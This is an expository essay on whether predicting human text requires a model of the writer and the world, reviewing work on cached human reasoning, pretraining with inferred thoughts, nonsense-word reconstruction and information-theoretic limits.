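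*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) suggests that if the complexity isn't in the stream of choices, much of it could be in the body, lower-level neural control, feedback from the senses, or the context that people share. A text predictor can ignore the body, but it still has to account for shared context. For example, "The traffic's bad by the bridge" can be so short only because the listener already knows what traffic is and which bridge the speaker means.

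The same problem affects the bit rates. Shannon got his one bit per character from people who already knew English and a good deal about the world. A guesser who knew neither would need up to 4.8 bits. Using the lower estimate for web text by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues would cut the typist's rate from 10 bits per second to about 5, even though the typist would be doing exactly the same thing. These rates measure how much uncertainty remains for a very good predictor, not how much a program must learn to become one. To that extent, they are compatible with everything Sutskever says about prediction.

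The bound on computation still holds, because it requires only that one brain could do the work in the time available, however complex that work was.

### Whose judgement is it?

The bound also assumed that the predictor has the writer's brain and information, but in practice it has neither. *The cave allegory revisited* adapts Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, and compares GPT to a blind oracle in a deeper cave that only hears the prisoners talking. The oracle would have to work out who is speaking and what they have seen, which the speakers already know.

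Let w stand for a possible writer together with everything that writer knows. The best prediction is then an average over the possibilities:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(w | text) × P(next word | text, w).

Suppose a bulletin is equally likely to come from a forecaster who has seen rain on the radar and writes "rain" 90% of the time, or from one who has not looked and writes it 30% of the time. A predictor that doesn't know which forecaster wrote the bulletin does best by giving "rain" a 60% probability, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. If it knew, its average loss would be 0.68 bits. Identifying the writer therefore reduces the loss on this word by about 0.3 bits, so training rewards a network for using any clue to who is writing.

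Not knowing who wrote a text adds little to the number of bits needed to encode it. A predictor that kept a model of each of N writers, and gave more weight to the models that had predicted the text best so far, would need at most log₂ N more bits for a whole document than one that used the right model from the start. For all 8 billion people alive, that limit is about 33 bits, compared with perhaps 3,000 bits for a page of English.

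The predictor just described runs 8 billion models of people, so it can take more computation than a single brain does. A real network has to find shortcuts, such as guessing a writer's profession and country from a few phrases. Hidden knowledge can be even harder to infer, as the list of primes shows.

Most writers make it easier to infer what they know, because they want readers to understand them. A columnist who relies on an unusual fact will usually mention it, and a human reader can often see where the column is heading. People routinely make these inferences when they read this kind of text. A private diary offers fewer clues, because its author doesn't need to explain who "she" is or what happened on Tuesday.

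## Text as the stored result of costly human thinking

Copying a forecaster's judgement need not take more computation than the forecaster's brain used. It often takes much less, because somebody has already written the answer down. Programs save computation in the same way with a cache, a store of results they have already computed. A route planner may compare thousands of roads the first time it works out the fastest way from Leeds to Hull. If it stores the result, it can answer the next person who asks with almost no further computation. A cache helps only if someone asks the same question again before the answer changes, as it might if a bridge closed.

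Much writing stores the results of long work so that readers can use them without repeating it. Before electronic calculators, people multiplied large numbers with printed tables of logarithms. They looked up the logarithm of each number, added the two, and found the number whose logarithm was the sum. This took a minute with tables that had taken years to compile. Similarly, a published proof records the result of a search that may have included many failed attempts. A medical guideline can reduce several trials, and a committee's arguments about them, to one line about a dose.

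But the guideline also stores measurements. Someone with enough time could rediscover the proof from its starting assumptions, but nobody could work out how the patients responded by thinking alone.

### Finding an answer and repeating it

Finding a result can take far more steps than repeating it. For example, working out that 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679 by long multiplication means multiplying each of the four digits in one number by each of the four in the other. That takes 16 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. Repeating the answer only means copying eight digits. The gap grows with the size of the numbers. By the same method, multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 single-digit products, while the answer has only about 200 digits to copy.

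A language model trained on many copies of this line can reproduce it from memory. A model trained without it has to predict the answer from the left. The first two digits are fairly easy, since 3,500 × 5,500 is a little over 19 million, and the last is easy because 3 × 3 is 9. The five digits in between depend on most of the 16 products and on the carrying. Suppose each digit is a token, and a model gets the three easy digits right but assigns equal probability to every possibility for the other five. Its loss on the answer is about 16.6 bits, even though the irreducible loss is zero.

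The multiplication example comes from *Process vs. Product*, an essay that the software engineer Steve Newman wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model. He gave GPT-4 the problem ten times, and it got the answer wrong each time. Storing more answers would not have solved multiplication in general, because there are about 40 million different pairs of four-digit numbers and about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. The second figure is millions of times the number of tokens in a large training set.

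### Lookup in a single forward pass

One view is that language models hold humanity's past thinking as cached thoughts. This view is based on how a network produces a token. In one forward pass, it multiplies a numerical representation of the text by a series of very large matrices. These matrices can store an enormous amount of learned material, but the pass has few sequential steps, so it allows a lot of lookup and not much new computation. People also use both lookup and computation. For example, most adults remember that 6 × 7 is 42 but need a pencil for 3523 × 5573.

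On this view, a model can give a good explanation of why ice floats without having worked it out itself, because scientists worked it out, thousands of textbooks repeated it, and training stored it in the network's parameters. A model can hold the conclusions of far more specialists than any one person could, so it is more like a copy of people's collective knowledge than a copy of one mind. The view puts no limit on how clever a single output can be, because the stored conclusions can include brilliant ideas. But people had to have those ideas first, which is one reason to expect progress from imitation alone to slow down near human level.

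Besides recalling memorised results, a single pass can apply simple rules of thumb, such as the ones that give the first and last digits of the product. A model can also get around the limit of a single pass by writing out its steps, because each new token starts another forward pass that can read everything the model has written so far. Once the model has written "3523 × 3 = 10,569", later passes can look up that result in the text. Chain of thought therefore breaks a calculation too long for one pass into shorter ones, many of which appeared in the model's training data. A longer answer helps only if its sentences divide up the work.

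### What finished text leaves out

Caching makes text easier to predict when writers repeat one another, as they often do. When a result appears for the first time, it is harder to predict than to write, because the published text leaves out the drafts and calculations that the writer had. Yudkowsky's list of primes is an extreme case, but the same is true whenever an author states a conclusion without showing the reasoning.

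Newman thought GPT-4 was bad at complex tasks because language models are trained on the product of human work and not the process. Their training text includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots, and working programs but not the debugging. Schools teach multiplication by giving children a procedure and making them practise it, not by showing them thousands of correct answers.

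He also cited a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. If so, most of the training signal concerns other things, such as vocabulary and style.

Recording more of the process helps somewhat. Newman describes a Google tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made to their files. Starting from a blank file, it first wrote a working skeleton of a program and then added functions, much as a developer might. But a record of edits leaves out the thinking a programmer does while leaning back in a chair for five minutes.

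Some of what a text leaves out is impossible to infer from the earlier words. Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *REER-PT* that a sentence can be hard to predict because it depends on unstated reasoning or because it introduces an arbitrary name or date. If a biography says "she was born on", a reader cannot work out the date by reasoning. If it gives her birth date and later her age at her wedding, a reader can calculate the year of the wedding to within a year. Extra computation can therefore reduce a model's loss on the wedding year but not on the birth date.

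### Putting the thoughts back

Developers can try to supply the reasoning that a text leaves out. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat human text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They note that a person reading a research paper checks its claims against what they already know and tries to reconstruct the author's reasoning. They suggest that reading this way may be part of why people need much less text than language models to learn.

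Let X be a piece of text and Z the thoughts behind it. Then

p(X) = Σ p(Z) × p(X | Z),

where the sum runs over all the thoughts that might have led to the text. This is like the sum over possible writers, with thoughts in place of writers. An ordinary language model learns p(X) directly, so it has to account for the possible thoughts within its forward passes. Ruan and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the thoughts and the text together, and also to infer the thoughts from the text.

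Nobody had recorded the real thoughts, so the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to write plausible ones. They split mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini read each chunk along with the three before it, then wrote out the missing background knowledge and reasoning. One page included an instruction to shift the data so that its average was zero, with little explanation. The inserted thought was that the variances would otherwise come out wrong. The researchers randomly placed each thought either before its chunk, to teach the model they were training to think and then write, or after it, to teach the model to infer the thought.

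Ruan and colleagues further trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of web text and about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts, repeating this data roughly five times. They compared it with copies of TinyLlama trained on different data with the same budget of 8 billion training tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM).

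| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same web text, repeated | 5.74 | 5.76 | 27.31 |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repeats | 11.18 | 13.27 | 30.63 |
| Paraphrases of the web text | 11.06 | 12.43 | 31.40 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.36 | 21.08 | 34.51 |
| Web text with inferred thoughts | 25.38 | 33.59 | 35.87 |

The researchers had expected the model trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh text to set an upper bound on performance. But the model trained with inferred thoughts did better on all three tests, with only about a seventeenth as much human text.

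Another run suggests that the thoughts helped only partly because they explained the text beside them. The researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks of text, and the model still scored 22.38 on MATH and 20.17 on GSM8K. So about 17 of the 20 points gained on MATH over repeated web text, and about half of the gain on GSM8K, did not require the thoughts to be next to the text they explained. Much of the benefit may have come from training on worked reasoning of any kind.

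GPT-4o-mini is also much better at mathematics than TinyLlama, so it may simply have passed on some of its ability. To test this, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama write its own thoughts, after a warm-up on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. For each chunk of a new collection of text, it proposed four thoughts. A program then picked one of the four at random, with the chance of each in proportion to

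w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

The top of the fraction is high if the thought is plausible in itself and makes the text likely. The bottom is the probability that the model would propose this thought after seeing the text. Dividing by it corrects for the model proposing some thoughts more often than others. The researchers trained a new copy of TinyLlama on the text with the chosen thoughts, used that copy to generate better thoughts for the same text, and repeated the process.

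MATH scores rose for three rounds, and the resulting models beat models given the same amount of training on the text alone. Choosing from more candidates, up to eight, also produced better models. The text stayed the same from round to round and GPT-4o-mini generated nothing new, so the improvement between rounds came from extra computation on text the model already had. This is good evidence that finished text contains more than a model learns from ordinary training on it.

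The experiment was limited to a small model and nearly all the text was mathematical. GSM8K scores fell over the rounds when the prompt included a few worked examples, though they stayed above those of models trained on text alone. The decline disappeared when the researchers trained the models specifically on GSM8K problems. They suggest that so much mathematical text may have made the model worse at handling the everyday language in word problems.

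The inferred thoughts are also unlikely to be what the authors thought. GPT-4o-mini had already seen each chunk when it explained how someone might arrive at it, and explaining a step is usually easier than finding it. Its thoughts were tidy arguments from premises to conclusion, and they left out the search for those arguments, including the false starts and revisions that Newman had in mind.

### Later experiments

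Ruan and colleagues' models became better at solving problems, but *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not become better at predicting ordinary mathematical web pages. If human text is hard to predict because the thoughts behind it are missing, learning from those thoughts should also lower the loss on human text. Kim and colleagues did find this effect on general web text, when they trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of it and measured the loss on other web text with no thoughts added.

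They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write up to 32 thoughts for each document and inserted them between its parts to make one very long document, which they call a megadoc. With 32 thoughts per document, the loss was as low as they would expect from training on 1.80 times as much human text. They also tried 32 paraphrases of each document. The equivalent figure was 1.48 times when the paraphrases were shuffled in with other documents, and 1.64 times when they were joined end to end with the original. Joining the paraphrases therefore gave half of the improvement over shuffling that the megadocs with thoughts gave, without any inferred thoughts.

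When joining the paraphrases, Kim and colleagues got slightly better results by putting the human document last. They suspect that a model learns more by reconstructing a detailed original from a simpler version than by simplifying the original, because reconstruction is harder.

The model that wrote the thoughts was again much more capable than the models that learned from them. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that it did more than pass on its knowledge. When they made the learning model five times larger, and so closer to the writer in ability, the thoughts lowered its loss by more. But they did not train a writer on the 200 million tokens alone, so some of the gain may come from what the writer already knew rather than from thinking harder about that text.

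In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler method on a larger scale. They start from a mathematical text in which the token "890" is the result of several steps of reasoning about polynomials and divisors. A competition problem with that answer asks for the largest whole number n such that n + 10 divides n³ + 100. Dividing leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900, so n is 890. A model that sees only the problem and "890" can easily memorise the answer but will learn little that helps with other problems.

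Wang and colleagues had existing models write an expert's thoughts about each document, then placed those thoughts after the document. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the thoughts and one without. The model trained with thoughts scored 21.8% on MATH and 50.1% on GSM8K, while the other scored 9.1% and 19.2%, although it was trained on about three times as many documents. A thought placed after a document can't make that document's words easier to predict, so the model must have learned something more general from the thoughts, perhaps how to work through a problem in writing, which the tests allowed it to do. This fits Ruan and colleagues' result with unrelated chunks.

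Que and colleagues put their notes before the sentences they were meant to explain. A program looked for about one sentence per thousand tokens that was hard to predict but that a model judged a reader could infer from the context. It kept only notes that made the following text easier to predict without giving it away. Because the notes were selected for improving prediction, that improvement is not independent evidence that they supplied the right reasoning. A fairer test is how well a model trained on the annotated text does on other tasks. A model with 680 million parameters made modest gains there, of up to 2.07 percentage points.

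Training on text with inserted thoughts can also make a model worse. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, trained two base models on a further 10.5 billion tokens. Llama-3-8B averaged 22% on five reasoning tests after training on text with thoughts, and 10% after training on the same amount of raw text. But Qwen3-8B, which started out much stronger, fell from 91% on GSM8K to 64% after training with thoughts and to 82% after training on raw text. It recovered to 89% when the researchers also rewarded it for thoughts that led to accurate continuations. Copying another model's reasoning seems to help mainly when a model has seen little of it before.

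### What stored results can and cannot explain

Caching is a good explanation of how a model can answer questions on thousands of subjects with little computation per token, because people did the hard thinking before training began. If this is right, removing worked reasoning from the training data should hurt recall much less than reasoning. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a test of this on a model with 600 million parameters, trained on synthetic questions and answers. Retraining the model without the reasoning traces between questions and answers lowered its factual recall scores by only 0.5 points on average, but lowered its score on a test of reasoning about nuclear topics by 10 points. Its score on a truthfulness test also fell by 9.1 points, which doesn't obviously follow from the distinction between recall and reasoning.

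Caching also explains much of the value of chain of thought, since a model can combine many short steps from its training data even if the whole calculation never appeared there. But it doesn't explain how the model chooses the right steps. When a model correctly multiplies two ten-digit numbers by writing out the work, it almost certainly has no stored answer. Even if the model has stored the method of long multiplication, applying it to new numbers is different from looking up an answer, and calling both "caching" makes the idea too broad to explain much. For a problem with no standard method, the model also has to find a promising approach and detect when it fails, and a store of finished results doesn't provide those abilities.

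Newman may have underestimated how much of a process a network can learn from that process's products. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles. Training on the winning moves without any reasoning raised the single-attempt success rate at every model size. Training on reasoning followed by the moves made the larger models more likely to find a solution at least once in 16 attempts, especially on the harder puzzles.

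Newman allowed that language models might learn to talk themselves through complex problems, but he was sceptical and thought that even this would require special training on the process. Developers have since provided some of that training without recording how people think, by rewarding a model when its own attempts reach correct answers.

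## The middle view: text carries a second-hand model of the world

A stored answer is useful only to someone who has the concepts in it. The phrase "cloud thickening from the west" depends on people having divided the sky into clouds and the horizon into directions. A child learning English learns these divisions along with the words. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, describe a vocabulary as thousands of ready-made abstractions that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. They conclude that a powerful enough program trained to predict text also learns a compressed model of the world. This model is second-hand because it relies on distinctions that people chose to name.

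The middle view combines Sutskever's claim that predicting well leads to a model of the world with Levine's claim that people had already picked out the parts of the world that matter to them.

### What a vocabulary contains

Their clearest example is number words. Very few people could invent a system of words for exact quantities, but children learn one easily. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if everyone around them uses numbers.

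Other evidence comes from people who lose language or never get it. After a stroke that damages language, people can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, which requires attending to one feature and ignoring the rest. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble working out what other people think. Adults with language damage mostly keep this ability, so Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language helps to build it but isn't needed to use it. All these people could also see and touch things, so the evidence shows that language can improve a model of the world, but not that it can supply one on its own.

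For the stronger claim, they turn to language models. They argue that a network trained to predict the next word well learns the structure that produced the text, which they call "the world through human eyes". They include causes in this structure, which is surprising because a learner that only observes usually can't tell causation from correlation. A barometer falls before rain, and no number of paired readings will show whether the barometer causes the rain. But people have also tampered with barometers and written that this didn't affect the weather, and a network can learn that conclusion from text. That doesn't imply it could predict the result of an experiment nobody has described.

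### Recovering meaning from nonsense

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested how much a model can recover when most of the meaning is missing. They replaced most or all of the content words in English passages, such as nouns and verbs, with random made-up ones, so nothing about "zawk" suggests a chair. They kept the word order, the function words ("the", "if", "but") and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". Then they asked language models, with no special training for the task, to translate the result into ordinary English.

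One sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk." By itself, this could mean that a man ate a toasted bagel or bought a used book. When the sentence appeared in a longer passage of similar nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, had "a second chair".

The researchers also used news and social media posts that were too recent to be in the training data. The table gives some of the results. Those for the first two passages are from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for the Reddit post are from OpenAI's o3.

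| Passage | Original | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of US law | Federal rules on medical device labels override a state law on hearing aids | Federal rules on cigarette labels override a state law |
| Sports post, tested on the day it appeared | The Steelers want a player who had 88 receptions with the Dolphins | The Giants want a player who had 88 receptions with the Eagles |
| Reddit post | A shopper asks if Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw | A shopper asks if the flavouring MSG is safe to eat |
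| The same post, with "the Netherlands" put back | As above | A shopper asks if Dutch smoked beef is safe to eat as sold |

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this through constructions, the patterns that make up a language, which range from single words to whole sentence templates. Each pattern allows many meanings, but a combination of patterns allows far fewer. The sports post still has its original numbers, and few activities involve doing 88 of one thing for 884 of another. Once the model has identified the sport as American football, what it has learned about players' contracts suggests that "$12 proose" is $12 million.

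Bayes' rule gives a more exact account. Let t be a possible English passage and s the nonsense version. Then

P(t | s) ∝ P(t) × P(s | t),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Because the made-up words are random, P(s | t) is about the same for every passage that fits the pattern, and zero for the rest. The best guess is therefore whichever fitting passage people are most likely to write. This also accounts for the mistakes. Cigarettes are a more familiar subject for warning labels than hearing aids, and nothing in the nonsense favours the Steelers over the Giants. The sports writer had warned readers not to forget a player's years of "relative mediocrity", which the model turned into "steady growth". Both phrases are common in writing about sport, but the change reverses the writer's point.

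The results are good evidence that the models have learned what kinds of situations people describe and how the parts of each fit together. But the task never requires a model to work out what would happen if something changed, so the results are not evidence of a world model in the strong sense.

It is also hard to tell how typical the examples are. The researchers measured how similar the original and translation were for 150 passages of 250 words each by comparing numerical representations of the texts. They call this a rough metric and have yet to publish the full results. They can't rule out that the legal passage was in the training data. When they replaced every content word in it with "BLANK", Gemini 3 Pro still correctly named the state as Massachusetts, which the grammar alone could not reveal. But they never saw a model recover the hearing aids, which suggests that the models were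 reconstructing the passage rather than reciting it.

They also had a model play The Gostak, a text adventure written in English grammar with an invented vocabulary. The game rejected several of its commands with "That's not a dape I recognise." After about ten minutes of play, the model defined "dape" as a recognised or valid command. Fan-compiled dictionaries for the game may have been in the training data, but models without web access failed to translate the language unless they had played first. The model seems to have used its knowledge of how such games usually go to learn new words from the results of its own actions.

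In the nonsense passages, the most likely text is usually also the best answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the two conflict. They asked models to write in invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in English, describing the languages but giving no examples. A model that relied on which words usually occur together would often tend towards a wrong answer. They tested four models, one of them both with and without chain of thought, and collected 50 outputs from each version for each rule. For each rule, at least one model clearly complied, and most models followed most of the rules. The effect was weaker in Llama, the only base model. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models sometimes form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, and they don't identify those abstractions.

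### A technology for passing on what people know

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) agree that language models absorb human knowledge, but doubt that this makes the models much like a person who finds things out. They class the models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what they know. They distinguish this from seeking the truth. Someone can pass on a belief faithfully whether or not it is correct, while seeking the truth means testing the belief against the world and revising it when it fails. A student who gives a correct exam answer may have memorised it, or may understand the subject well enough to predict something new.

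They tried to separate the two with a task about tools. One problem was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, using a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The pot would work, while the lid is associated with coffee but wouldn't help. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool. The 42 children, aged three to seven, picked the associated object 88.4% of the time in that task and the useful object 85.2% of the time when solving problems. The 30 adults scored 84.9% and 95.7%. Five language models did almost as well as people on the associations but much worse on the problems, where they still tended to choose the associated object, such as the lid.

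Another task used a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. The researchers described the children's observations to language models, which struggled to infer the rule. Since the models had the same data as the children, being unable to touch the blocks doesn't fully explain their difficulty. They also had trouble drawing conclusions from the data.

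These models date from early 2023 or before, and the paper's full title ends with "(yet)". Their scores are weak evidence about current models and don't establish a limit on what a text predictor can learn. But passing on beliefs still differs from testing them, because a network trained on finished text can check a claim only against other text.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to market prices. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a shopper can use it without knowing how the goods were made, but nobody can work back from the price to what each person knew. Farrell and colleagues argue that models also summarise text, and can reorganise it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. They expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate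 in rare or new ones.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the mechanism in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). A prompt selects the part of the model's learned distribution that follows prompts like it. The model also smooths, treating contexts that look different as similar and giving them similar continuations. This lets it respond sensibly to prompts that never appeared in training.

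Shalizi borrows a distinction from the writer Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which a community stores and hands down. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it. Shalizi thinks models provide stored intellect, not creative intelligence. In the slides for his March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he argues that generative AI mechanises tradition. It uses formulas to retrieve and combine what people have recorded, and much of human culture is also formulaic, with traditions as its formulas. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), add that researchers with access to a model and its training data can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors.

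Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas object that nobody can look up "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" in a catalogue. This is a good reply to the claim that a model only retrieves text, but Shalizi's account also includes smoothing, which depends on what the model treats as similar. To connect the nonsense about "$12 proose" with football contracts, a model has to respond to the roles that players, teams and money have in a deal, because the original words are gone. Smoothing of this kind is similar to what Lupyan and colleagues call a compressed model of the world. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such a model can discover anything that the culture has not already recorded.

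### Does language have to mirror the world?

Some critics deny that fluent text prediction is evidence of a world model. In a May 2026 essay, *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and someone discovers an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. The discovery would be extraordinary, but we would still want to know what the symbols meant. Barenholtz thinks language models are in the same position, because a model represents "red" by its position relative to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", without any exposure to redness itself. He concludes that language works by generating its own continuations rather than by describing reality, and that people may use it this way too. He also reports, in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), that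 fixed word vectors contain much of the information about places and dates that researchers have found inside language models.

The essay gives a good reason to think a learner can become fluent without any contact with the world, but it doesn't show that the patterns in language are independent of the world. "Red" appears near "firetruck" because people paint firetrucks red. Phillip Hart, commenting on the essay, similarly says that people built the structures of language while trying to refer to things. The tablets could be tax records, with harvests on the left and the tax due on the right. An algorithm that predicted the tax would then have captured a fact about that civilisation, even if nobody could read the script.

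Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that a program could use rules about words in place of knowledge about the world. People reject the grammatical sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A program that had never seen either could instead give each noun its own grammatical category and learn a rule that lets apples be in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn a rule for every combination that makes sense. Spiegel suspects that language models do something like this, because training keeps only what helps with prediction, so a network will probably learn whatever predicts text and is easier to learn than a world model.

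But the special rules may not be easier to learn. With 10,000 nouns there are 100 million possible claims that one thing is in another, and many will never appear in the training text. Storing a rough size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers and also covers the pairs that never appeared. By Spiegel's own principle, a network should often learn the sizes instead. These sizes would still be second-hand, since they come from what people wrote, but they would be a small piece of a world model in the weak sense.

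Spiegel's argument is stronger for physical tasks. He says that nobody can sweep a floor or wash dishes with pen and paper, and that such tasks require knowledge people can't fully put into words. He also points out that models learn the concepts people arrived at after hundreds of thousands of years, but not how to form new ones. Lupyan and colleagues consider those same ready-made concepts the great advantage of learning from language.

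### Two routes to the same prediction

A network might learn people's methods of reasoning from text as well as their concepts. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano asked whether a model's most useful thinking reproduces human reasoning or is the model's own way of working out what a human would say. Suppose a weather forecaster sees that the pressure is falling and the wind has shifted, and concludes that rain is coming. A network could predict the bulletin by going through the same steps, in which case its ability comes from copying the forecaster's thinking. Or it could estimate the chance of rain by a method no forecaster uses, and then work out what this forecaster would write.

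Log loss can't tell these apart, because both methods could give "rain" the same probability, and the loss would then be the same.

Christiano suggested comparing two ways of using the same model to predict the outcome of a news story. It could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict how a person would reason step by step about what will happen next. If the imagined person's conclusions are more accurate, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful human reasoning steps. Those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people, so reasoning learned this way can be sound.

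In 2023 he thought that direct prediction and imitating human steps each did better in some ways. Direct prediction benefits from a model's unspoken knowledge of how news stories go, which people lack. But he thought imitating human steps was generally the most useful way to apply models to economically valuable work. A nearly perfect predictor would gain little from the human's steps, though he expected AI to transform the world well before models became that accurate.

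Reasoning step by step also gives a model more forward passes, which complicates the comparison. A better answer might come entirely from the extra computation and not from the human steps. To check this, a researcher could keep the reasoning the same length and replace one step with a mistake that people often make. If the model's conclusion changes as a person's would, the model is probably relying on the steps. If it still reaches the right answer, it must have got there some other way.

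## When a report can be predicted without modelling what it reports

Christiano's test could show whether a network predicts a forecaster's words by following the forecaster's steps. Whether or not it does, the network may need to model very little about rain. How much it needs to model depends on what the forecaster looked at and how much of that appears in the forecast.

### The chain from world to text

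Information about the weather gets into a bulletin in two steps:

world (W) → person (X) → text (T).

In the chain W → X → T, W is the state of the world, X is everything the person knew about it, and T is what the person wrote. The arrows mean that the world affects the text only through the person. An automatic weather station fits the same chain, with the instrument in the person's place.

Mutual information measures how much learning one of these reduces uncertainty about another:

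I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W | X).

H(W) is the uncertainty about the world before you know X, and H(W | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the forecaster's radar is right 90% of the time. Before looking at the radar you have 1 bit of uncertainty about rain, and afterwards 0.47 bits, so the radar supplies 0.53 bits. If on one day in ten the forecaster carelessly writes the opposite of what the radar shows, the bulletin is right 82% of the time and supplies only 0.32 bits.

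The data-processing inequality is the general rule:

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; X).

The text cannot carry more information about the world than the person had, and processing the text cannot add any. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this holds for every transformation, deterministic or random.

X can also stand for the combined knowledge of a library's authors, as with the coastal and inland forecasters, so the inequality doesn't limit a predictor to what any one writer knew.

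### Having information and being able to use it

The inequality limits the information in a text, but not the work needed to use that information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes measuring information relative to what a limited reader can compute. By this measure, decrypting the messages creates usable information, which the ordinary inequality seems to rule out.

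The two ideas are compatible, as a formula in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes clear. Let A(b) be the most information about some mechanism that any procedure with a computing budget of b can extract from the data. Then

A(b) ≤ A(b + 1) ≤ total information in the data.

More computation can help a reader extract more of the total information available, but it cannot increase that total. Publishing the factors of a large number adds no information, since the number already determines them, but it lets readers use the factors without having to compute them.

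### A diary with a bad forecaster

Each day's entry in an imaginary diary begins with 20 readings, each 0 or 1 and as random as a coin toss. The entry then records a forecaster's call, "rain" or "dry", followed by the actual weather. The forecaster looks only at the first reading and says "rain" if it is 1 and "dry" if it is 0. It actually rains when the number of 1s among the 20 readings is odd.

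Any predictor has a loss of 20 bits a day on the readings. Its loss on the call is zero once it has learned to copy the first reading. Its loss on the outcome is 1 bit a day unless it has learned the 20-reading rule, which reduces that loss to zero as well. Learning most of the rule doesn't reduce the loss at all, because a predictor that uses only 19 readings can't do better than chance at predicting whether the twentieth will make the total odd or even.

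The call doesn't help predict the rain either. When the first reading is 1, the other 19 are equally likely to contain an odd or even number of 1s, so the forecaster is right half the time. The call therefore contains none of the full bit of information about the rain that was in the forecaster's 20 readings.

Now suppose the diarist writes down only the first reading. A predictor can still get the call right every day, but it can no longer reduce the 1 bit on the outcome, because even a predictor that knew the odd-number rule couldn't apply it.

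| What the diary contains | What the predictor has learned | Loss on the call | Loss on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 readings | To copy the first reading | 0 bits | 1 bit, avoidable |
| All 20 readings | The odd-number rule as well | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Only the first reading | To copy the first reading | 0 bits | 1 bit, irreducible |

The theorem in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* leads to the same conclusion for the last row. The mutual information between a model's answers and the right answers can't exceed that between its input and the right answers. Here the input carries no information about the right answers, so no model of any size can beat chance.

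### Learning the odd-number rule

Even when the diary contains all 20 readings, a network may fail to learn the rule. Suppose a learner knows that rain depends on whether a certain group of the readings contains an odd number of 1s, but doesn't know which of about a million possible groups it is. Each day's outcome rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong groups, so a month of entries is nearly always enough to identify the right one, and standard algebra finds it quickly.

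Networks don't learn this way. For rules of this kind, which mathematicians call parities, the small adjustments made during training are almost the same whichever group is the right one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained with a version of gradient descent, learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above some minimum size. The result covers only a simple kind of network, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient training can learn parities if it uses small enough batches and carefully chosen starting values.

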